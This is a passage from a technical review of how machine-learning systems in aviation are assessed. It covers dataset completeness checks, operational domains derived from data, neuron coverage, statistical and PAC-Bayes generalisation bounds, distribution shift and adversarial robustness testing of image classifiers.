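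The partners also compared the speech data with the real population, using a checklist from BSA, a software trade association. Women made 25.3% of the recordings but are only 4.9% of the world's pilots, controllers and maintenance technicians, so the data failed the check. The match was good for pilots (women made 5.6% of the recordings, against a reference of about 5%) but poor for controllers (49.5% against 20%). The dataset therefore has too many women to be representative, even though it has too few women with certain accents to be complete. If an assessor asked the developer to fix the first problem by deleting recordings of women, the second could get worse.

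The partners applied the same checklist to collision avoidance. They divided the distances between aircraft into four classes of risk and found that 94.87% of the entries they examined were in the "safe" class, beyond 2,000 feet, and none were between 1,001 and 2,000 feet. They attributed this uneven distribution to their choice of classes. Their figures support a more specific explanation. The data contain only 39 distinct distances, each with the same number of entries, and 37 of these distances are beyond 2,000 feet. The tables are a grid of possible encounters chosen by engineers, so they can be complete and still contain no information about how often drones meet at each distance.

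Cleanlab, a commercial tool with an open-source version, uses a trained model's outputs to find suspicious samples. On 60,000 images of handwritten digits, it marked 2,602 as outliers, 722 as near-duplicates and 120 as probably mislabelled. The MLEAP Consortium repeated the analysis with a deliberately worse classifier, 75% accurate instead of 97%, and found that the tool's output depended on the model as much as on the data. The new "outliers" were mostly clear digits that were hard for the classifier, and the "near-duplicates" included pairs of ones and zeros. On the damage photographs, the tool found similar shares of blurred dent images in the training, validation and test sets, between 6.5% and 7.7%. It also suggested three labelling errors, all of which were false alarms.

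A more basic problem was that the lightning-strike dataset had only 37 photographs, of which 28 were for training, six for validation and three for the final test. With one mark in each of three test photographs, a detector can find only 0%, 33%, 67% or 100% of the marks, so the test cannot show whether the detector meets a 95% target.

The developers had enlarged the dataset by making 20 altered copies of each lightning-strike example and five of each dent. The partners plotted the results with principal component analysis, which reduces each image to a few coordinates that keep as much of the variation between images as possible. The lightning-strike examples filled their part of the plot much more evenly than before, which suggested better completeness, but the pattern for dents had changed markedly, which suggested worse representativeness. Even the apparent improvement needs caution,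 because altered copies of a few dozen photographs cannot contain a kind of damage that none of the originals showed.

Another measure, entropy, describes how varied the pixel values in an image are. The partners found averages of about 7 bits, compared these with theoretical maximums of 19.6 and 23.9 bits based on the number of pixels, and concluded that the photographs were simple. That comparison looks doubtful, because if the program counted how often each of 256 shades occurred, as is usual, the maximum is log₂ 256 = 8 bits whatever the size of the image. The averages would then be close to the maximum. Consistent with this, the highest values were close to 8 bits for both kinds of photograph, despite their different sizes.

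Measuring the distance between sets of speech recordings was the least successful method. A dataset compared with a copy of itself should score 1, but with the first embedding network it scored 0.85, 0.88 and 0.66 on three attempts, apparently because the network produced different numbers for the same recording each time. The partners then used three other networks to compare three spoken commands with three others that meant the same, such as "increase the sound" and "volume up". The average scores were 0.86, 0.66 and 0.52, and the highest-scoring network's results varied between 0.76 and 0.91 from run to run. The partners did not take the method any further.

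The MLEAP Consortium called the results encouraging and dismissed few methods, but reported that no tested tool isolated even a subset of the factors that affect completeness and representativeness. A developer therefore cannot tell from a poor score whether to collect more data, correct the labels, rebalance the classes or train a better model, and experts have to work that out case by case. The report attributes the difficulty to the lack of a reference, because an objective estimate of either property requires knowledge of the full extent and distribution of what the system will encounter. It recommends combining several methods, before and after training, and having developers document which ones they chose and why.

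### Deriving the operating conditions from recorded data

Since MLEAP ended, ISO and IEC have published ISO/IEC 5259-2 (2024), a standard for measuring data quality that the study had used in draft. Standard definitions make results easier to compare, but they do not supply the missing reference. Usually experts write down the operational design domain and developers collect data to fill it. In *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data* (2026), Christensen, Köster and colleagues at the German Aerospace Center instead try to obtain the reference from data, by calculating the domain from recorded operating states.

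Each recorded state, such as a set of speeds, distances and angles, becomes an anchor point. Around anchor i, a bell-shaped function αᵢ(x) gives any other state x a score that is 1 at the anchor and falls towards 0 with distance. The scores from all N anchors combine into one:

α(x) = 1 − (1 − α₁(x)) × (1 − α₂(x)) × … × (1 − α_N(x))

A state that scores 0.6 from each of two anchors and nothing from the rest has a combined score of 1 − 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.84. A state belongs to the domain if its combined score reaches a threshold. The method makes the bells wide where anchors are close together, so that the bells merge into a continuous region, and narrow around isolated anchors. It sets the threshold using held-back records, so that it should wrongly exclude no more than a chosen share of future states, provided those states come from the same source as the records. If the developers know of states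 outside the domain, the method narrows the nearby bells until those states score below a set limit.

The usual geometric alternative is a convex hull, the smallest shape without dents or holes that contains all the data, but it also includes any gap in the middle. When Christensen and colleagues removed a region from data for a vertical collision-avoidance system, the hull wrongly included 54.7% of test points in that region. Their method included 4.2%, and only 0.55% once they supplied points from the region as known exclusions.

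They also tested the method on vertical and horizontal collision avoidance systems, for which the true domains were known. They used 622,110 recorded states for the vertical system and 385,925 for the horizontal one, and set the threshold to exclude at most 10% of future states. More than 99% of the points that the method accepted were in the domain. But it accepted only 59% of the in-domain points for the vertical system and 46% for the horizontal one, because the recordings contained no states from large parts of either domain.

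A derived domain therefore shows where data exist. As the researchers acknowledge, it does not show where operation is safe, since it includes dangerous states that occur in the recordings and leaves out harmless ones that do not. It is also circular to measure a dataset's completeness against a domain derived from the same dataset, and the result will be good almost automatically. The method is more useful alongside a domain that experts have written independently, because the developer has little or no data for states that are in the experts' domain but not in the derived one.

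### The argument for random samples

Nessler, Doms and Hochreiter (2023) take a stricter position in *Functional Trustworthiness of AI Systems by Statistically Valid Testing*. They criticise the draft European AI Act and the standards being prepared for it, which in their view would create a false impression of trust. They argue that a valid assessment needs a definition of the domain of use precise enough to sample from, minimum performance requirements based on risk, and a test on independent random samples from that domain.

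The argument rests on the fact that a random sample of all approaches, unlike the tools above, tends to contain every feature in about its true proportion, including features nobody has thought of. A test set that a developer has matched to actual use in weather, time of day and distance may still differ from it in something nobody listed, such as reflections from wet roofs beside the runway. A condition that occurs on 1% of approaches would be absent from a random sample of 300 only about 5% of the time. The proportion of failures in a random sample is therefore an unbiased estimate of the failure rate across all approaches, and statisticians can calculate its uncertainty.

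Such domains are hard to define and harder to sample. The landing camera's future approaches cannot be sampled before it enters service. The developers could fit cameras to aircraft already in service and choose approaches at random from the recordings, but those would represent the airports, seasons and operators of the recording period. They would also have to sample whole approaches rather than individual images, because a thousand images from ten approaches share ten runways and ten kinds of weather, and so contain much less information than a thousand independent images. Nearly all the approaches in a random sample would take place in ordinary conditions, and a hazard that occurs once in 100,000 approaches would appear, on average, once in 100,000 samples. The MLEAP Consortium counts obtaining reliable information about real distributions among the main difficulties, and says that it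 usually takes extensive expert work.

Developers can partly solve this by dividing the domain into listed conditions, sampling at random within each one, testing the rare conditions more heavily and weighting the results by each condition's share of use. They still need to know those shares, but random sampling protects each result against unlisted differences within its condition. Where even this is impossible, Nessler and colleagues are right that the test result does not support a failure rate for the domain. The result can still be useful, because a hand-picked test that makes the camera fail proves that a weakness exists.

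### Measuring how much of the network the tests exercise

Test data could also be inadequate in a different way, by leaving parts of the network unused. Ordinary structural coverage cannot reveal this because, as Bezzecchi and colleagues explain, every input exercises all the neurons to some degree, so a single test already gives a full score. Pei, Cao and colleagues (2017) therefore proposed a stricter measure in *DeepXplore*. Neuron coverage counts a neuron as covered only if its output exceeds a chosen threshold on at least one test input:

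neuron coverage = neurons whose output exceeds the threshold on at least one test input / all neurons

Their program searches for inputs that raise this coverage and make several networks trained for the same task disagree. A disagreement means at least one network is wrong, so nobody has to label the inputs first.

Coverage depends heavily on the threshold. If one image makes four neurons output 0.05, 0.3, 0.6 and 0.9, its coverage is 100% at a threshold of 0, 50% at 0.5 and 25% at 0.75. Some types of neuron always have a positive output, so any single image gives them full coverage at a threshold of 0.

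Ma, Juefei-Xu and colleagues (2018) proposed finer measures in *DeepGauge*. One records the range of outputs that each neuron produced during training, divides it into k equal sections and calculates the share of sections that the tests reach. A single test gives each neuron only one output, so it can score no more than 1% when there are 100 sections per neuron. Another measure counts outputs beyond the training range, where unusual behaviour seems more likely.

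These refinements make a high score harder to achieve but do not clarify what it means. No requirement states what an individual neuron should do, so covering one does not test any particular requirement. The measures also count each neuron separately, although the output depends on their combinations. Even if each neuron is either on or off, 100 neurons have 2¹⁰⁰ possible patterns, yet two inputs can cover all 100 neurons if each input switches on a different half.

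In experiments, neuron coverage has mostly been a poor guide to finding faults. In *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?*, Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues (2020) added a term rewarding higher neuron coverage to existing programs that alter images to make a network fail. Higher coverage went with fewer defects found, less natural images and a stronger bias towards particular output classes. In *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2022) repeated another critical study and extended it to a larger network and sharper images. They confirmed that coverage-guided methods uncovered defects less effectively than methods that calculate which change to an image will most increase the network's error.

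Defenders of the idea have replied that the early measures were too crude. Yuan, Pang and Wang (2023), in *Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing*, accept that coverage of single neurons correlates little with the quality of a test set, and propose measuring the joint distribution of outputs across a layer instead. In their experiments with images and text, this measure correlated strongly with the diversity of the test set and guided a search towards more varied errors. Diversity is a reasonable aim when looking for faults, but it is closer to completeness than to representativeness, so a good score would still not justify an estimate of the failure rate.

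MLEAP suggests a more modest use for neuron coverage. On the handwritten digits, the MLEAP Consortium found almost identical coverage for the validation and test sets, as expected of two samples from the same source. With thresholds between about 0.3 and 0.5, images that the network classified wrongly activated more neurons on average than those it classified correctly. This counts against the view that more activation means a better test, but it could help a developer pick out unusual images for inspection. For the lightning-strike detector, the consortium took the activation patterns as a sign that the network had learned a robust representation and that the datasets were reasonably representative of one another. The evidence for this is very thin, because there were only six validation photographs and three test photographs.

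An assessor can reasonably ask a developer to investigate neurons that no test has activated, since those neurons might respond to inputs missing from the data. But 100% neuron coverage is not a comparably good reason to believe that the tests are sufficient.

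## Generalisation: predicting performance on new data

An assessor can use ordinary statistics, but not neuron coverage, to judge whether a test is large enough, provided the test cases are a random sample of actual use. The share of unacceptable outputs on data that the developers kept out of training estimates the expected error E_out, and the assessor needs to know how far that estimate could differ from the true value by chance.

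### The held-out test

Let E_test be the share of unacceptable outputs among n test cases. The test flatters the network if E_test is lower than E_out by some margin ε or more. In 1963 the statistician Wassily Hoeffding published a limit on the probability of this, which takes four steps to derive:

1. Each case has a loss of 0 or 1. Subtract each loss from E_out and add up the n differences to get a total D. The test is flattering by ε or more exactly when D ≥ nε.
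2. For any positive number s, that is the same as e^(sD) ≥ e^(snε). The probability that a positive quantity reaches a threshold is at most its average divided by the threshold, so the probability of a flattering test is at most the average of e^(sD), divided by e^(snε).
3. If the cases are independent, the average of e^(sD) is a product of n averages, one for each case. Hoeffding proved that each of these is at most e^(s²/8) when losses lie between 0 and 1.
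4. The probability is therefore at most e^(ns²/8 − snε). This is smallest when s = 4ε, which gives:

Pr(E_out ≥ E_test + ε) ≤ e^(−2nε²)

Setting the right-hand side equal to δ, the accepted risk of a misleading test, gives the required number of cases:

n = ln(1/δ) / (2ε²)

For a margin of one percentage point at 95% confidence, ε is 0.01 and δ is 0.05, so n = 2.996 / 0.0002, or about 15,000. Reducing the margin a hundredfold, to a hundredth of a percentage point, makes the sample ten thousand times larger, or about 150 million independent cases. If each case is one approach, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft each making ten approaches a day would take about 41 years to collect them.

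An assessor who also wants to rule out an unduly pessimistic test result has to replace ln(1/δ) with ln(2/δ), which raises the two figures to about 18,400 and 184 million. The MLEAP Consortium uses this version and calculates that a margin of a hundredth of a percentage point at 99% confidence needs 265 million cases. A footnote in its report gives almost 50,000 cases for a margin of one point at 90% confidence, but its own formula gives about 15,000.

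Hoeffding's limit holds for any error rate, including rates near 50%, where results vary most from sample to sample. It is therefore looser than necessary when errors are rare. If the landing camera fails on 118 of 15,000 test approaches, or 0.79%, Hoeffding's limit puts the true rate below 1.79%, while an exact binomial calculation puts it below about 0.92%. At that failure rate, about two million approaches would be enough to reduce the exact calculation's margin to 0.01 percentage points. With no failures in 15,000 approaches, the exact upper limit would still be about one failure in 5,000.

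All these figures assume that the cases are independent, that they come from the same source as future inputs, and that nobody used them to build or choose the network. Developers can easily break the last condition without noticing. Suppose they train 1,000 networks that all have a true error of 5%, test each on the same 1,000 images and keep the best. If the networks err independently, the best will typically get about 30 images wrong, so the developers would report an error of 3%.

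If the developers fix all k candidates before the test, they can correct for the choice. The probability that at least one candidate gets a flattering result is at most k times the probability for one, so the required sample becomes:

n = ln(k/δ) / (2ε²)

With 1,000 candidates and a one-point margin, this requires about 50,000 cases instead of 15,000. More cases are needed if the developers look at each result before designing the next network. Even if they react only to whether the score went up, 100 rounds can lead to about 2¹⁰⁰ different networks, and the formula then gives about 360,000 cases. Unless an assessor knows how often the developers used the test set, the assessor cannot put a definite margin on a reported error. Having somebody else hold a test set that the developers have never seen avoids the problem.

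### Bounds calculated from the training data

Held-out data cannot be used for training, which is a real cost when a developer has only a few hundred photographs of damage. A bound that needed only the training data would avoid it. Hoeffding's limit does not apply directly to the training error, because the training program picked the weights to fit those very examples. However, the correction for choosing among k candidates suggests a solution, which is to treat training as a choice among every network the program could have produced. If there are K of them, then with probability at least 1 − δ:

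E_out ≤ E_in + √[ (ln K + ln(1/δ)) / (2n) ]

A computer usually stores each weight in 32 bits, so a network with W weights can take at most 2^(32W) forms, and ln K is about 22 × W. An image classifier with 424,810 weights and 60,000 training images then has a penalty of 8.9, or 890 percentage points. Specialists call this bound vacuous because an error rate cannot exceed 100%, so the bound would be true of any network. Under this formula, the penalty falls below 100 points only when there are more than about 11 training examples for each weight.

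#### Capacity

The best-known refinement replaces the count of networks with the VC dimension, named after Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis. This is the largest number of inputs that a type of model can label in every possible way. A straight line can divide three points into two classes in all eight ways, provided the points don't lie on one line. No set of four points can be divided in all sixteen ways, so the VC dimension of a straight line is 3. For a neural network, the MLEAP Consortium gives the VC dimension as roughly the number of weights times the number of layers. The same classifier has four layers with weights, which puts its VC dimension at about 1.7 million, so 60,000 images are still far too few.

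*Understanding Deep Learning Requires Rethinking Generalization* (Zhang, Bengio and colleagues, 2017) showed that a bound cannot work for large networks if it depends only on the type of network, the number of examples and the training error. Standard networks learned all the labels in a set of training images, even when the labels were chosen at random from ten classes. A network trained this way does no better than chance on new images, so it is wrong 90% of the time. The bound has the same value for random labels as for real ones, so it must allow an error of 90% in both cases. A useful bound has to take account of the particular weights that training produced.

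#### PAC-Bayes

PAC-Bayes bounds do this by measuring how far training has moved the weights from a starting point. ("PAC" is short for "probably approximately correct".) They concern a network whose weights are drawn at random from a probability distribution. Before seeing the data, the developers choose a distribution π over weights, the prior. After training they choose another, ρ, usually centred on the trained weights. The computer scientist David McAllester derived an early bound of this type in the late 1990s, which the MLEAP Consortium states in this form:

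E_out(ρ) ≤ E_in(ρ) + √{ [ KL(ρ‖π) + ln(1/δ) + (5/2) ln n + 8 ] / (2n − 1) }

- **E_out(ρ)** is the expected error on new data, averaged over networks drawn from ρ.
- **E_in(ρ)** is their average error on the training data.
- **KL(ρ‖π)** is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much ρ differs from π. If both are bell-shaped with the same spread σ, it is the squared distance between their centres divided by 2σ².
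- **ln(1/δ)** is the price of confidence. It is only 3 at 95% and 4.6 at 99%.
- **(5/2) ln n + 8** comes from the proof and is small.
- **2n − 1** grows with the number of training examples n, so more data shrinks the penalty.

The bound holds with probability at least 1 − δ if the examples are independent and the loss lies between 0 and 1. Nearly everything depends on the divergence, as the penalties for 60,000 examples at 95% confidence show:

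| KL divergence | Penalty, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1.8 |
| 5,000 | 20 |
| 120,000 | 100 |
| 2,300,000 | 438 |

Developers can reduce the divergence by giving ρ a wider spread, but the larger random changes to the weights then raise the training error. The method therefore gives good results only for networks that still work when their weights change a little. The bound also fits safety approval poorly, because it covers an average over random networks, while the aircraft carries one frozen network. Developers need a further argument, or another version of the theorem, to apply the result to that network.

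#### Compression

Compression bounds rely on the fact that few networks have short descriptions. If a coding scheme chosen before training can describe the network in b bits, b × ln 2 replaces ln K in the earlier formula. With 60,000 examples, a network that fits into 10,000 bits has a penalty of 24 percentage points. The bound applies to the compressed network, which may behave slightly differently from the original. This matters less if the developers install the compressed version.

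#### How tight the bounds have become

After many vacuous results, Dziugaite and Roy (2017) obtained a useful bound in *Computing Nonvacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep (Stochastic) Neural Networks*. They trained a stochastic network to tell the handwritten digits 0 to 4 from 5 to 9 and adjusted ρ to make the PAC-Bayes bound as small as possible. The bound on the error was 16.1%, and the error on test data was 3.4%. In *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds at the ImageNet Scale* (2019), Zhou, Veitch and colleagues combined PAC-Bayes with compression for a network that sorts photographs into 1,000 classes. Their bound of 96.5% was non-vacuous because it was below 100%, but it was too loose to help an assessor.

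Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues (2022) went much further in *PAC-Bayes Compression Bounds So Tight That They Can Explain Generalization*. They trained networks in a form that compresses well and proved upper bounds on the error on new data of about 33% for Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing, and about 94% for ImageNet. Using part of the training data to choose the prior lowered these bounds to about 10% and 41%.

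If developers train a network on half the data, centre the prior on it and then change almost nothing, the divergence is close to zero and the other half of the data acts as a held-out test. This explains the improvement, and it means that the most informative bounds get much of their strength from held-out testing, the method they were meant to replace. They are still scientifically valuable, and a developer with very little data may gain something from using every example twice.

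More recent work covers language models. *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale* (Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues, 2025) derives a bound that allows for the dependence between successive words in a text. The bound tightens as models grow, provided the training data grow in proportion. It limits the average loss in predicting the next piece of text, which is very different from the failure rate of a safety function.

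### Whether the measures rank networks correctly

A bound too loose to limit the error might still help developers choose between networks, if networks with lower bounds generalised better. Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues (2019) tested this in *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them*. They trained more than 10,000 convolutional networks, a type suited to images, varying settings such as depth, width and learning rate. They calculated more than 40 measures for these networks, some from theoretical bounds and some from earlier experiments.

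Each measure's score is the share of pairs of networks it put in the right order minus the share it put in the wrong order. A perfect measure scores 1, a useless one 0 and a reversed one −1. Several measures based on norms, which express the overall size of the weights, had negative scores, so a developer who relied on one of them would tend to pick the network that generalised worse. Measures of sharpness, which describe how quickly the training error rises when the weights are perturbed, did best. These include measures derived from PAC-Bayes bounds.

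Dziugaite, Drouin and colleagues (2020) argue in *In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization* that averages of this kind hide failures. A measure might order 90% of all pairs of networks correctly and still be wrong whenever the two networks differ in depth, so it would mislead a developer choosing a depth. They therefore judged each measure by its worst performance across many such situations, and none was reliable in all of them. Both teams worked with small, standard images, so there is little evidence that even the better measures would work for a runway camera.

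### MLEAP's results on small and large networks

The MLEAP Consortium tried several generalisation bounds, beginning with Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of 60,000 training images and 10,000 test images in ten classes. It trained three convolutional and three fully connected networks and calculated bounds at 95% confidence, first from assumptions about the weights and then from the trained weights.

The bounds in the table limit the generalisation gap in cross-entropy loss, which is −ln(p) when the network gives the correct class a probability of p. A network that gives all ten classes the same probability has a loss of 2.3. The partners wanted the average loss to stay well below that, and the gaps they measured were at most 0.4.

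| Network | Weights | PAC-Bayes (McAllester), before training | PAC-Bayes (McAllester), after | Compression (Arora), after | Stability (Hardt), after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected 1 | 567,434 | 4 | 1.2 | 3 | 1.74 |
| Convolutional 2 | 1,226,090 | 6 | 1.8 | 21 | 1.54 |
| Convolutional 1 | 1,502,650 | 7 | 1.8 | 9 | 1.62 |
| Fully connected 3 | 3,644,634 | 11 | 2.4 | 13 | 1.60 |
| Convolutional 3 | 8,312,914 | 17 | 2.9 | 4 | 1.59 |
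| Fully connected 2 | 22,474,890 | 28 | 4.9 | 13 | 1.67 |

None of these values is small enough to guarantee acceptable performance. The bounds also rank the networks differently, with the smallest first under McAllester's bound and last under Hardt's. The values before training mostly reflect the size of the network, and McAllester's are consistent with a divergence of about four per weight. When the partners tuned the fully connected networks on validation data, they expected the configuration with 11 layers to do best on new data, although the bounds had ranked the one with five layers best.

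Some of the numbers are also less reliable than they look, because they come from bounds whose assumptions may not hold. Hardt's bound assumes a convex loss, which has a single valley, but the loss of a deep network has many. McAllester's bound assumes a loss between 0 and 1, but cross-entropy has no upper limit.

The partners then redesigned a convolutional network to make the bounds smaller, cutting it to 424,810 weights. After training, Catoni's PAC-Bayes bound fell from 14.4 to 0.8 and McAllester's from 1.8 to 1.3, while accuracy on the test images dropped from 91% to 89%. Adding Catoni's 0.8 to the training loss of about 0.2 limits the expected loss to about 1. That loss corresponds to a typical probability of 37% for the correct class, so another class could still score higher. The 10,000 test images give a much stronger guarantee. If nobody used them to choose the network, Hoeffding's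 bound puts the network's true error below 12.2% with the same confidence.

In another experiment, the partners inflated n by adding slightly rotated and shifted copies of the clothing images to the training set. The loss on the test images fell until the set reached 100,000 images, 40,000 of them copies, and then rose as they added more. A developer who entered a million images into a bound as if they were independent would calculate about a quarter of the penalty for 60,000, although the test loss had been rising since 100,000.

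For the aviation applications, the differences were extreme. These are the bounds after training:

| Application | Weights | Lin | Catoni | McAllester | Tolstikhin–Seldin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collision avoidance | About 13,000 | 0.1 | 0.014 | 0.06 | 0.008 |
| Dent detection | 7 million | 4,642 | 52 | 15 | 468 |
| Air traffic speech | 310 million | 7 | 2,255 | 90 | 16,425 |

The bounds for dents and speech are vacuous, and the MLEAP Consortium estimates that tight ones would need more than a billion training examples. The consortium calls its calculations a naive application of the theorems, because it did not adapt the networks to the bounds and treated complex layers as fully connected. Lotfi and colleagues had already obtained a limit well below 100% for Fashion-MNIST by designing the training around the bound. The consortium's experiments therefore show what an applicant would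 get by applying published formulas to an existing deep network, not the best bounds that theory can give.

The bounds succeeded for collision avoidance, where the networks were small and the tables had hundreds of millions of entries, but the result still depended on the choice of bound. When the partners retrained one of the 45 networks and calculated nine bounds for it, four were below 1 and five were above. Even the small values limit the average error in the network's estimates rather than how often it chooses the wrong command. The network estimates a score for each possible command, and the drone follows the command with the lowest score. Two scores may differ by only 1%, and the bounds permit an average error of a few per cent, which could change the command.

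This application also has the least need for a bound. The network's task is to reproduce a finite table, so its developers can check every entry. For 600 million entries and 13,000 weights, that takes about eight trillion multiplications, which a modern graphics processor can do in minutes. This gives the exact error on the table without assuming random sampling. A statistical bound based on the table does not give the error between grid points or in flight, because the grid is not a random sample of real encounters.

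### Objective LM-04

EASA described guaranteeing adequate performance on unseen operational data as "the main challenge" for learned systems (Aviation Today, 2021). Two objectives in its guidance address this problem. Applicants should provide quantifiable generalisation guarantees in the form of bounds (LM-04) and verify those bounds with test data (LM-14).

A vacuous bound is enough to satisfy both objectives. An applicant with the dent detector could report a limit of 15, measure a much smaller gap on the test data and declare the limit verified. Any network would pass, including one that detects nothing. The MLEAP Consortium acknowledges that its deep networks formally satisfied LM-14 in this way, but that this gave no confidence in their performance. An assessor should therefore ask for a bound low enough to matter to the safety assessment, stated in the same unit as the requirement.

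A bound from a held-out test can meet that standard. With 1,000 independent test photographs, Hoeffding's limit gives a margin of 3.9 percentage points, whatever the size of the network. However, this bound is available only after training, and LM-04 is partly meant to guide the choice of network beforehand. Developers can still calculate in advance how many test cases they will need, which is probably more useful to them than the pre-training bound from McAllester's formula, which is 28,372 for the dent detector.

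The consortium proposes what it calls generalisation assurance, in which applicants combine bounds with statistical tests, simulation and an analysis of the remaining errors. It also points out that aircraft safety assessment already requires conservative assumptions where there is uncertainty. By that logic, the assessment should use the upper limit on the error rather than the measured value.

LM-04 is part of guidance that EASA is still developing, separate from the agency's 2025 proposal for detailed specifications on trustworthy AI. Public comments on that proposal closed in March 2026, according to AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, and a second proposal is to apply the framework to individual areas of aviation. The draft third issue of the guidance, open for comment until August 2026, also covers reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error.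 Bounds for supervised learning do not carry over easily to such systems, because their actions affect their later inputs, so the examples are not independent.

### New data from a slightly different source

Every bound so far compares a measured error with the expected error on inputs from the same source. With data from 150 million approaches flown by operator 1, the landing camera's developers could establish its failure rate for that operator, 0.79%, to within 0.01 percentage points. That calculation would not show that the camera's failure rate for operator 2 is 0.83 points higher.

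Even a careful attempt to repeat a data collection can produce data that differ systematically from the original. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) collected 10,000 new test images for ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, following the original procedure as closely as they could. Existing classifiers were 11 to 14 percentage points less accurate on the new images than on the original test images. Chance cannot explain this drop, since Hoeffding's margins at 95% confidence are about 0.6 points for the 50,000 original images and 1.4 points for the new ones.

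The worldwide reuse of the original test set did not seem to explain the drop in scores. If models had merely been tuned to the old images, the newest and best-scoring ones should have lost the most. But the classifiers kept almost the same order on the new images, and those with higher original scores had, if anything, smaller drops. The remaining explanation was that the new images were slightly harder. The researchers had selected them partly by how often human annotators agreed that an image showed its supposed class. When they chose only the images with the highest agreement, the average score was about two points higher than on the original test set.

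In *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (2020), Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues traced much of the drop to the matching of these agreement rates. Each rate came from a small number of annotators and so contained random error. Some images scored above their true rate by chance, and this affected the new images more than the old ones. After correcting for this, they estimate that only about 3.6 of the original 11.7 points remain unexplained. The correction makes the classifiers look better but gives an assessor little reassurance, because a subtle sampling flaw had changed the measured error by several times the statistical margin, and a skilled team had missed it while trying to avoid such flaws.

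The classifiers at least kept the same order when the source of the data changed. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) show in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* that a test may not separate good networks from bad ones at all. They trained networks several times with the same data and settings, changing only the random starting point. The networks scored almost the same on held-out data, but their performance differed much more when conditions changed. For example, networks trained to detect diabetic eye disease performed differently on images taken with a type of camera that was absent from their training data.

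The training data did not determine which features a network should use, so different training runs produced networks that relied on different features. For example, two networks for a landing camera might score the same on the test approaches even though one finds the runway by its edges and the other by its painted markings. Only the network that uses edges would keep working at an airport with worn paint. A larger test set from the original airports would not help an assessor tell the two networks apart.

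Later research disagrees about how well an ordinary test score predicts performance on data from other sources. *Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) found that, for many natural changes of source, models with higher accuracy on the original data also had higher accuracy on the new data, and the relationship was nearly linear. It was much weaker for tissue images from a hospital that had supplied no training data. *WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2021), the collection of tests that includes this task, reports that a standard model's accuracy fell from about 93% at the training hospitals to about 70% at the new one.

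Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) suspect that the favourable results come partly from the choice of benchmarks. They argue in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* that many popular benchmarks lack the kind of change that makes a misleading feature stop working. If so, a straight line on those benchmarks is weak evidence about a product whose network may have learned such a feature.

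Developers can test for this more directly by keeping whole airports or hospitals out of training, instead of a random selection of images from all of them. The sample size is then the number of airports or hospitals. With 20 airports chosen at random, Hoeffding's margin for the average error across airports is 27 percentage points at 95% confidence, however many images each airport supplies.

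## Robustness measured by testing

A developer with images from only 20 airports can still test the landing camera under many more conditions, by altering those images or collecting new ones that differ in a known way. The right test depends on the kind of disturbance:

- Adversarial examples: inputs that somebody has changed slightly in order to cause an error. The tester sets a limit on the change and runs a program that looks for the most harmful change within it.
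- Corruptions: fog, blur, sensor noise and other degradations that nobody aims at the network. The tester usually adds artificial versions to existing images, at several strengths.
- Changes of scene or object: worn runway paint, an unfamiliar kind of vehicle or an odd viewing angle. Simple changes to pixels rarely produce these, so the tester needs new photographs or a simulator.

For adversarial examples, testers report robust accuracy, the share of test images that the network gets right in every permitted version. It equals 1 minus the worst-case error. For corruptions they report an average. If E₁ to E₅ are the network's error rates at five strengths of fog, then:

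corruption error for fog = (E₁ + E₂ + E₃ + E₄ + E₅) / 5

Benchmarks average the error over all types of corruption. Some first divide the error on each type by a reference network's error on the same type, so that the hardest corruptions do not dominate the average.

### Searching for the worst input

Much of the research uses CIFAR-10, a collection of photographs in ten classes. Each photograph is 32 by 32 pixels, with 3,072 colour values between 0 and 255. Researchers usually let each value change by up to 8 levels in either direction, written as ε = 8/255. That gives up to 17 options per value and about 10³⁷⁸⁰ versions of each photograph, far too many to test.

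Random sampling is a poor substitute for searching for the worst case, because a tester who adds random noise could run thousands of trials without seeing anything close to it. Suppose that moving any one input value by one level raises or lowers the score of the correct class by 0.001. If all 3,072 values move by 8 levels in random directions, most of the effects cancel, and the score typically changes by 8 × 0.001 × √3,072, or about 0.4. If every value moves 8 levels in its harmful direction, the score falls by 8 × 0.001 × 3,072, or about 25.

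The standard search finds the harmful directions with the same calculus as training, but it changes the image instead of the weights:

1. Start from the original image or a random permitted version of it.
2. Calculate how the loss would respond to a small change in each colour value.
3. Move every value a small step in the direction that raises the loss.
4. Return any value that has passed the limit to the limit.
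5. Repeat until the network makes an error or the time runs out, then try again from other starting points.

Testers who cannot see the weights can make trial changes and keep those that lower the score of the correct class.

Any error the search finds is real, since anyone can check it by running the network on the altered image. But a search that finds no error may have got stuck before reaching one. Measured robust accuracy is therefore an upper bound on the true value. A better search may reduce it, but only a mathematical proof can guarantee a minimum.

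### Defences that later tests overturned

This optimism has misled many researchers. There are more than 3,000 papers on adversarial robustness, and *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) describes evaluation in the field as error-prone and tending to overestimate robustness. One reason is that a defence can obstruct the search for errors without removing them. For example, a 2020 design called k-winners-take-all keeps the strongest outputs in each layer and sets the rest to zero. Tiny changes to the image then alter which outputs are kept, so the calculation in step 2 gives misleading directions.

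Croce and colleagues responded with a standard test and a public leaderboard. The test, AutoAttack, runs four searches with fixed settings, one of which does not use the calculation in step 2. An image counts as a failure if any of the four succeeds. In a large study, AutoAttack gave lower figures than the original papers for almost all the defences. The leaderboard also accepts results from searches that somebody has designed for a particular defence, and it ranks each network by the lowest figure known. These were some of the scores on RobustBench for CIFAR-10 in April 2026:

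| Network | Year | Ordinary accuracy | Robust accuracy, AutoAttack | Robust accuracy, lowest known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training, no defence | – | 94.78% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
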